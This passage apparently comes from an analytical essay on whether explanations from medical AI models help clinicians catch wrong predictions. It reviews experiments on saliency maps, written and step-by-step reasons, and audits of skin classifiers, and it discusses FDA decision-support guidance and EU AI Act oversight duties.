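Clinicians can sometimes check a prediction without an explanation or a readable model, as the Norwegian clinicians did when they replayed the videos of infants, so Premise 5 is false as a general claim. Outside testing is a better safeguard than an explanation against the X-ray failure, and so is a readable model against the asthma failure, if an equally accurate readable model exists. The premise is most plausible when a model that can't be replaced with a readable one assesses a patient whose combination of findings was rare or absent in every test.

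### Two hard cases

Take first a clinician and an accurate opaque model that disagree when there is no time for further tests. A dispatcher believes that a man has fainted, and the system reports a cardiac arrest. The caller's answers about his breathing are unclear. Assume that the system is right 90% of the time and the dispatcher 75% of the time, whether or not there is an arrest, and that their errors are independent. The disagreement then multiplies the odds of an arrest by three:

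(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 3

If 1% of calls are arrests, the odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. The dispatcher is still probably right that the man has fainted. But if failing to start chest compressions on someone in arrest is 50 times as bad as starting them on someone who isn't, compressions are worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1/51, about 2%, so the dispatcher should tell the caller to begin. Waiting for an explanation would be a mistake, because each minute without compressions lowers the chance of survival, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes.

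The same reasoning gives a different answer for the man on the stairs. Suppose an opaque model gives a 90% chance of a heart attack, but the doctor has heard the murmur and suspects a torn aorta. The model's accuracy was measured across patients with and without murmurs, and its inputs didn't include this man's murmur. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about patients like him, and heart attack drugs could kill him if his aorta is torn. The doctor has good reason to withhold them, though delay is also dangerous if he is having a heart attack. A list of the model's inputs would help the doctor more than an explanation of this prediction.

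In the second case, a hospital must choose between an accurate opaque model and a less accurate one that comes with full explanations. Suppose that among 1,000 patients the opaque model is wrong about 100 and the readable one about 140. To make up the difference, clinicians who read the explanations must remove at least 40 more errors than they add. If they catch a third of the 140 errors, they remove about 47. If they also overrule 2% of the 860 correct predictions, they add about 17. The readable model would then finish with about 110 errors, still more than the opaque model's 100. Clinicians would actually need to remove more than 40 errors on balance, because doctors using the opaque model would also catch some of its errors using their own judgement.

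Based on these numbers, the hospital should choose the opaque model. According to Abgrall and colleagues, one study found that members of the public also put accuracy before explanation in medical scenarios, though not in criminal justice. But the case for the opaque model depends on the error count being right. The 1990s team also faced a more accurate opaque model and rightly turned it down. Their test measured who died after the usual care, but they needed to know who could safely go home. A model that makes 100 errors in predicting the first may make more in predicting the second. A hospital should therefore check whether the test matched the decision before it considers how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

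### What remains if premise 4 or 5 fails

If experts cannot detect failures by reading explanations of single predictions, the main argument for requiring an explanation with every prediction fails. Explanations would still be useful to the people who build and inspect models. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor has more time than a doctor, can compare thousands of patients, and can use a solver to search for dangerous rules such as the one about asthma.

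A doctor would also still have the duties in premise 3, to give the patient reasons for the decision and to admit when the main reason was an opaque model. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and should understand the input data and their quality. So even defenders of black boxes want a kind of expert review, though of the model's output instead of its reasons.

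For that review to work, everyone must know what the output means. Pierce and colleagues cite a survey that found 44 different definitions of acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, among models that predict it. A doctor who reads "high risk of kidney injury" without knowing which definition applies cannot judge whether the prediction is right or decide what to do about it. Pierce and colleagues argue that clear definitions should always be required, but that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating a current patient. In their view, scientific explanation matters mainly for future patients, whose care will improve if researchers find out why a prediction works.

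If premise 4 holds but premise 5 fails, explanations are one safeguard among several, and a hospital can choose the cheapest one that deals with the likely failure. Amann, Vetter and colleagues took a similar position in 2022, recommending that the need for explanations be assessed for each system. Cinà and colleagues would let developers choose their method of explanation but require them to justify the choice. Readable models would still be preferable wherever they are as accurate as opaque ones, since the patient would lose nothing.

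## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions

The argument for reviewable explanations depends partly on the testable claim that clinicians who see a model's reasons will reject more of its wrong predictions. Researchers have shown clinicians predictions with explanations in dozens of studies, but most could not have confirmed or refuted this claim.

### What a good test needs

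A test of whether clinicians catch errors has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot in which all the diagnostic advice was correct. In such a test, explanations that made people follow any advice would look as helpful as explanations that made them better at judging whether the advice was right.

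Some participants also have to see the prediction without an explanation. Otherwise researchers can only compare explained predictions with no AI at all, and a good prediction may help clinicians even without an explanation.

Researchers have to report results separately for the model's right and wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only its predictions correctly diagnose 70 of those 80 patients and 12 of the other 20, for a total of 82. Doctors who also see explanations correctly diagnose 76 of the 80 and 9 of the 20, for a total of 85. The explanations raise overall accuracy by three percentage points, but doctors who see them catch three fewer of the model's errors.

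*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people judged explanations of predictions about medical images. Half had about ten participants or fewer. Of the 33 that measured trust with a dedicated instrument, 24 found that explanations increased trust. Only six explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases the model had got wrong. Two of these reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the six, the COVID-19 study by Bergomi and colleagues, can't isolate the effect of explanations because it had no group without them.

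### Obvious faults in a saliency map

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an experiment in 2023 that met all of these requirements. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

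The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw a saliency map with each prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

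Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of advice.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians had lost. Chance could explain that gain, since the results are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults and stop relying on the predictions. The biased predictions mainly lowered specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

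This is strong evidence against relying on saliency maps to expose a biased model. It is weaker evidence about explanations in general, because clinicians have to work out for themselves what a highlighted patch of bone means. They could have questioned the sentence "The model predicts pneumonia because the patient is over 80" without having to interpret an image. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, and some might have been more careful with a real patient.

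### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether written reasons work better than saliency maps. With help from a classifier, 623 people without medical training and 153 primary care doctors each judged 12 photographs of skin. Each person saw one of four randomly assigned displays: the prediction with the classifier's confidence, a saliency map, similar images, or written reasons.

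GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote the reasons. A separate classifier had made the prediction, so GPT-4V's text was an argument for that prediction, not a record of how the classifier had reached it.

The lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from an ordinary mole. The classifier was right about exactly ten of each person's 12 photographs. Its help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether it was right. These are the changes in percentage points:

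| Display | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons look best in the last column and worst in the one before it. Wrong advice did more harm when it came with written reasons than when the prediction was shown alone, and the difference was statistically significant. People followed the classifier more when its prediction came with written reasons, even when dermatologists had rated those reasons as poor.

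In one case the classifier misclassified an atypical mole as melanoma. GPT-4V supported the mistake by writing that the mole's two halves did not match, an established warning sign. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see. A lay person would find this kind of error very difficult to catch.

If the effects in the table held for classifiers of any accuracy, people would be more accurate overall with written reasons than with the bare prediction whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer could therefore show that written reasons improve overall accuracy even though they make people worse at catching the classifier's errors. Overall accuracy also gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight.

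The doctors had a harder task, naming up to three diagnoses for each photograph without a list of options. The most important cases came from four diseases, including Lyme disease and a cancer of the immune system that affects the skin. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Seeing the AI's prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing it with written reasons raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant, and the true effect of adding reasons could range from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of four.

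Wrong predictions hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors use their expertise to resist bad advice. But the doctors were right about only one case in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have been misled, but their score would have stayed the same.

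The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who were never right when the classifier was wrong. This measure has the same problem. A doctor who ignores the classifier and has an 11.5% chance of being right about each of two cases it got wrong has a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both, and so would usually count as deferential. The 320 medical students who did the same task were deferential more often than the doctors, perhaps because they trusted the classifier more or because they knew less about skin.

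The doctors did not follow good advice closely either. The classifier was right about 80% of the time, but after seeing its predictions the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%. They often seem to have kept their own first choice and added the classifier's below it. A doctor who is slow to adopt any advice will also be slow to adopt wrong advice, whether or not it comes with reasons.

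Written reasons may have helped the doctors judge how sure to be. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This could be valuable, since a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague. But because the comparison is with no AI, part of the improvement may come from the prediction and its confidence score, not the reasons. The reasons were also riskier for doctors who saw them before making up their own minds, because the share of these doctors who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher.

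### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's diagnostic quiz, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

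| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points |

The only significant gain was among radiologists given step-by-step reasons, who scored 7.2 points higher than those given a single diagnosis (margin of error 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

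Their own figures on wrong advice don't support that conclusion. The next table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4, depending on whether its diagnosis and its explanation were right. (The single diagnosis usually came with a few words of explanation, or a paraphrase of the case, which the researchers also graded.)

| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasons |
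|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists agreed with it about 30% of the time, whether they saw step-by-step reasons or little more than the answer. The reasons helped them resist errors only in comparison with the ranked list. The radiologists also don't seem to have judged the advice by its reasoning, because they accepted correct diagnoses 94% of the time even when the steps leading to them were wrong. Accepting those diagnoses was good for accuracy, but an expert reviewing an explanation should not accept it when its steps are wrong.

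Doctors in the list group agreed with wrong answers 80% of the time, which is striking because a ranked list resembles a doctor's own differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The cases may also have contributed to the high agreement, since GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. A radiologist may reach the same wrong diagnosis as the model independently, particularly when the scan is misleading.

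Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasons came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its score from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, and one more right answer could raise the radiologists' average by as much as five percentage points. To remove this difference, the researchers kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were each right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant effect. Radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the single diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasons.

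Scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of the matched cases, so they provide little evidence about wrong advice. After adjusting for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the researchers found that the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasons as with a single diagnosis. But when they adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the advantage was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a hospital should ask a language model for its reasoning, if only because the answers improve, but almost no evidence that radiologists use the reasoning to catch mistakes.

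### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The reasons in both of those experiments came from language models, which may write a convincing argument for a wrong answer. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a model whose stated reasons determine its diagnosis. The model searches a magnified photograph of a skin lesion for signs that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the lesion's edge, and predicts melanoma if it finds at least two. The display names each sign and outlines its location, so a dermatologist can check for it.

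The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose photographs without AI, then with the AI's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well. Adding the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, but it raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's decisions by 18%. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. That increase could be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that the explanations helped clinicians notice the model's errors.

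The result was better in a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them melanomas, first with an AI's predictions and later with explanations too. Accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%, or by less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

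The researchers suggest several reasons why the explanations worked better this time. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each case, the classifier was more accurate, and the display showed only the sign detected with the highest confidence instead of every detected sign. Another possible reason is that the dermatologists had already seen the photographs by the time they saw the explained predictions. The researchers think this had little effect, because studies of radiologists show that doctors remember medical images poorly. The study had no group that saw the predictions without explanations twice, which would have shown whether seeing the photographs again made a difference.

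The later model's explanations are also less closely tied to its diagnoses. To make the model more accurate, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs, so the signs no longer determine the diagnosis. The better result came with the less faithful explanations, but too much else had changed to attribute the difference to faithfulness. A display that prompts a dermatologist to look for black dots might improve the dermatologist's diagnosis whether or not the model relied on them.

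### Whether clinicians look at the reasons

An explanation can only expose an error if the clinician pays attention to it. In the 2025 melanoma study, cameras recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. When dermatologists saw a prediction without an explanation, they made about 14 fixations per case if they agreed with it and 20 if they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 17 and 23. Dermatologists therefore looked more closely when they disagreed, whether or not they saw an explanation.

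In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) made the stakes more realistic. Nineteen intensive-care doctors in a simulated hospital room treated a mannequin as a patient with sepsis, choosing doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed a recommendation, supposedly from an AI, with four kinds of explanation. Some recommendations were unsafe, and a serious overdose or underdose of either treatment could kill a real patient.

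The doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation got about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not significant. The doctors' opinions of an explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

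For the blood-pressure drug, the doctors' final doses were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones. The doctors seem to have recognised bad advice by comparing the recommended dose with what they would have given. With so few doctors, the researchers could easily have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations. They also had no group that saw the recommendations without explanations, so they couldn't tell whether the explanations changed anyone's prescription.

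*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more direct test of whether doctors read the explanations. The model recommends an insulin dose and lists how much each feature contributed. For ten cases, the researchers kept the dose the same but shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. Experts checked that none of the resulting explanations was medically plausible. If doctors are as confident in a dose with a nonsensical explanation as in one with a sensible explanation, the content of the explanation has little effect on their confidence. Ten cases are too few for a firm answer, but the design separates the effect of a good explanation from the effect of having any explanation.

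Average results can also hide large differences between people. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations showed parts of earlier images that resembled the new one. One participant agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and attitude to AI did not predict who would benefit.

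Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, which means moving towards the model's estimate when it is better than one's own and ignoring it when it is worse. Participants did this for 65.8% of images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, which was not a significant improvement. With explanations, they ignored better advice about twice as often as they followed worse advice. The model was far more accurate than the participants at this task, which is not part of their normal training, so they would have done better to simply accept its estimates.

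### Where the results agree and why they clash

In three of the experiments, each clinician worked first without AI, then with a prediction, and then with both a prediction and an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans.

| Clinicians | Without AI | With prediction | With explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians diagnosing melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% right | 72.3% right | 73.2% right |
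| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% right | 87.7% right | 88.5% right |
| Sonographers | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 days' error | 14.3 days' error |

The prediction accounted for most of the improvement each time, and the further gain from the explanation was never significant. That small gain may come partly from practice, because the explanation was always shown last. When the neurosurgeons changed their answer after seeing an explanation, they changed it to a wrong one 31% of the time.

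Explanations also generally made clinicians more confident in these experiments. Confidence rose in both the 2024 melanoma study and the ultrasound study, where accuracy did not clearly improve. The effect on trust was less consistent. Trust rose among the clinicians diagnosing melanoma but not among the sonographers, some of whom found the explanations confusing.

When predictions were wrong, adding an explanation had mixed effects compared with showing the prediction alone. Saliency maps reduced the harm from biased models by about two points, step-by-step reasons left radiologists' agreement with wrong answers roughly unchanged, and named signs of melanoma raised agreement with wrong predictions by about five points. Written reasons made lay people do worse, which is the only statistically firm result, but it isn't about clinicians. None of these experiments shows that explanations help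 clinicians catch errors, and the evidence doesn't establish that explanations usually mislead them either.

Some of the results conflict because the teams chose different comparisons. The headline gain of 12.2 points for step-by-step reasons is relative to no AI. The gain is 7.2 points relative to a single diagnosis, and it is not significant in matched cases. Other results conflict because the participants differed in how much they knew. Wrong advice could hardly lower the accuracy of doctors who began at 11.5%, but it could substantially lower the accuracy of hospital clinicians who began at 73%.

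The studies also disagree about whether expertise helps people check reasons. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no such relationship. This may be because the first team asked how regularly clinicians used the technique, while the second counted their years in dermatology, and a doctor can work for many years without using the technique regularly.

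The form of the explanation probably matters too, but more detail does not reliably help. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with more detailed explanations of the predictions than with the simplest display. In another experiment, with 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, neither saliency maps nor maps with added numbers reduced reliance on wrong suggestions.

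The two safety tests with good results used a different approach. In one, ten clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a defense of a single answer. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because clinicians have to compare alternatives for themselves. The idea is promising, but little evidence supports it, since both studies were small and had the same lead author. The review's largest study of explanations by example had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and the study mainly measured their understanding, trust and satisfaction.

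Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical care. In one, 45 emergency doctors received predictions of COVID-19 pneumonia with saliency maps during their shifts, and did not change their diagnoses. Another reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. None of the 51 studies followed clinicians long enough to find out whether they learn to use explanations well or stop reading them.

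### The missing trial of abductive explanations

None of these experiments gave clinicians a formal abductive explanation, and no known controlled trial has. Ud Din and colleagues list 33 explanation methods from the studies they reviewed, and abductive explanations are not among them. The most similar methods are Anchors, which one study used, and a few that produce if-then rules. The review covers only medical images, for which exact explanations are hardest to compute, so it would not have included a trial that used symptoms or blood results.

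The 2024 melanoma study provides the closest indirect evidence. Its model predicts melanoma when it detects at least two signs, so any pair of detected signs is an abductive explanation of the model's last step. The clinicians saw all the detected signs, so they saw at least one such explanation whenever the model predicted melanoma. They could check every sign against the photograph but still agreed with about two thirds of the model's wrong predictions.

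A prediction of "not melanoma" is harder to explain in this way. Chanda and colleagues list ten signs of melanoma. If the model detects none of them, an explanation that guarantees its prediction has to state that nine are absent, because if it left out two, both could be present and reverse the prediction. A busy dermatologist is unlikely to check that nine signs are absent, even though missing a melanoma is more dangerous than a false alarm.

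Abductive explanations might help clinicians catch wrong predictions. Suppose a model like Jabbour's biased one took age as a recorded feature and predicted pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over. The abductive explanation for each of those predictions would be a single fact, "aged 80 or over". Clinicians who couldn't interpret highlighted bones on a saliency map might well reject a diagnosis based on age alone. A trial could test this by randomly assigning clinicians to see a biased model's predictions alone, with SHAP scores, or with abductive explanations.

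The trial would have to be large. Even with 457 clinicians, the estimated effect of Jabbour's saliency maps had a margin of error of about five points, so a typical study with ten or so participants could not detect a modest benefit. The trial would also need to include both kinds of error from the pneumonia example: a listed fact that should not count, and an omitted fact that should have changed the decision. An explanation could help clinicians catch the first and falsely reassure them about the second, and a trial that reported only overall accuracy would miss both effects.

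## How expert review is organised in practice

Hospitals already use predictive models, and people already review them. These reviews differ widely in who does them, what the reviewers see, when they see it and what they can change. The table lists these details for three models.

| Model | Who reviews | What they see | When | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk, 1990s | The research team | Readable rules from a simpler model | Before any use | Whether to use the model at all |
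| Cardiac arrest alerts, Copenhagen | The dispatcher | An alert without reasons | During the call | Whether to act on the alert |
| Cerebral palsy risk, Norway | The infant's clinicians | A risk and a graph of it over the video | After deciding on treatment | How closely to follow the infant |

A weak answer to any one of these questions can make the review useless. In the Copenhagen system, as Amann and colleagues describe it, the dispatcher is in charge and responsible at all times, but an alert without reasons gives the dispatcher almost nothing to judge it by.

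### Inspecting a model before anyone uses it

Specialists who inspect a model before use can compare many cases and notice a pattern that no single case would reveal. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues did this with five classifiers, each used to distinguish melanoma from harmless marks that resemble it. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were phone apps for the public. DeepDerm was a copy of a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm was an academic classifier whose later version had European approval. The fifth was built to imitate the winner of a 2020 competition.

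Saliency maps suit this task badly, because signs such as colour overlap or spread across the whole photograph. The researchers used altered photographs instead:

1. For each classifier, they trained an image generator to change a photograph just enough to change the classifier's answer. It made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
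2. They did this for magnified photographs and again for ordinary ones, which took ten generators in all.
3. They discarded pairs that had failed to change the answer or that contained visible flaws.
4. Two dermatologists, working separately, looked at the remaining pairs in random order without knowing the classifier's answers.
5. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and described in their own words how the two versions differed.
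6. The researchers counted these differences over thousands of images.

Each pair resembles a contrastive explanation because it shows a change that would alter the prediction. But no solver has proved that the change is the smallest possible, and a generator may change several things at once. Comparing two altered versions, instead of one altered version and the original, reduces the risk of attributing to the classifier a pattern that the generator tends to introduce.

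These were some of the differences the dermatologists found:

| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mark | Towards melanoma, with one exception | A recognised sign |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards melanoma in three classifiers | A recognised sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Possibly a trace of age or sun exposure |
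| Hair | Usually towards benign in magnified photographs, sometimes towards melanoma in ordinary ones | Possibly a clue to where on the body the mark is |
| Pinker image | Either way, depending on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in ordinary photographs | Not an established sign |

ModelDerm was the exception in the first row. In magnified photographs, which it was not trained on, it treated darker marks as a sign of harmlessness.

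Darker surrounding skin is the most worrying difference. It was the second most common in ordinary photographs and was most prominent in the competition-style classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers were reacting to skin tone or to lighting. Reacting to either could harm patients with dark skin, because camera makers have often tuned colour for light skin.

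To check one finding directly, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 magnified photographs and ran the classifiers again. A pinker tint made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the altered photographs had suggested. They couldn't check most of the other findings this way, because no reliable method can add an irregular pigment network, for example, to a photograph without changing anything else.

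The audit also shows why agreement with doctors is a poor substitute for accuracy. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most often about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma. None of the five did well on 282 photographs that were not in their training data.

The counts measure how often a difference appeared, not how strongly it affected the output, and dermatologists can only report patterns they can see and describe. The audit also covered typical photographs, so it provides little evidence about rare ones.

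The reviewers had the expertise and time to audit models but little power over developers. Developers of several other prominent classifiers refused to share their models, so the audit could not include them. Some skin apps were already available to the public when the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), appeared. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that such findings would let developers correct a model. An outside auditor cannot make them do so. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model has more influence, and could make an audit a condition of the purchase.

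### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether a clinician can review a recommendation helps to determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some clinical decision support from that definition, and so from device regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets the four conditions in the law. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

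1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as an ECG trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. The FDA takes this to exclude software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not "rely primarily" on them.

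For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends giving the professional four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, and how to obtain them
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results
- relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected values

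The FDA adds that it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the record to the criteria in a guideline. An abductive explanation could do this, but no item on the list requires one, and it would not replace the test results or the list of missing values. Developers may also satisfy the condition in some other way, because the four conditions are binding but the guidance isn't.

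The FDA published this version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, replacing guidance from 2022. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options fails the third condition, but the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The other change concerns urgent decisions. Under the 2022 guidance, software for urgent decisions failed the third condition. It now fails the fourth, because the FDA considers a professional "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. The FDA also expects automation bias to increase under time pressure. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, give pairs of examples:

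| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of future heart and circulation problems, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker | The same risk for the next 24 hours |
| A recommended course of care for chronic low back pain | The same for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

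*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, concludes that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions has not changed. It also notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. A warning about the next 24 hours clearly counts, but one about the next two weeks might not.

Software used to assess the man on the stairs would be regulated as a device. Faruq and Deoras's examples of devices include software that uses ECG reports and blood tests for heart damage to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. FAST-NSTEMI fits that description closely, so the exemption would probably not cover it, however good its explanations were. The skin classifiers fail the first condition for the exemption because they analyse images.

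This division makes some sense, since half a minute is too long to spend reading an explanation in some emergencies. But more time doesn't ensure that clinicians will notice errors. Those in Jabbour's study followed biased models even with no emergency to hurry them. The FDA's preference for lists of options also needs testing, because Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists accepted more wrong answers from a ranked list than from a single diagnosis, although the cases differed.

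The exemption therefore relies on clinicians' review instead of a prior FDA examination of the software. Limiting the exemption to less urgent decisions reduces the danger, because a doctor planning care for chronic back pain, for example, can usually change the plan later.

### The European duties and their dates

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Medical software can count as high-risk in two ways. It may be a medical device, or part of one, that an outside body must assess before sale under the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as evaluating emergency calls or triaging emergency patients.

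The duties most relevant to review are in four articles:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The developer | Make the system clear enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and risks |
| 14, human oversight | The developer | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it |
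| 26, use | The hospital | Assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs |
| 86, explanation | The hospital | On request, explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects someone, and the main elements of that decision |

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describe the purpose of the oversight duty as effective monitoring and intervention. A hospital could meet the duty without having a doctor approve every output, as long as someone suitable can intervene.

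Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that developers could follow to show compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online timeline last updated in October 2026. They published one standard that month, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Developers therefore have no official standard yet for effective human oversight.

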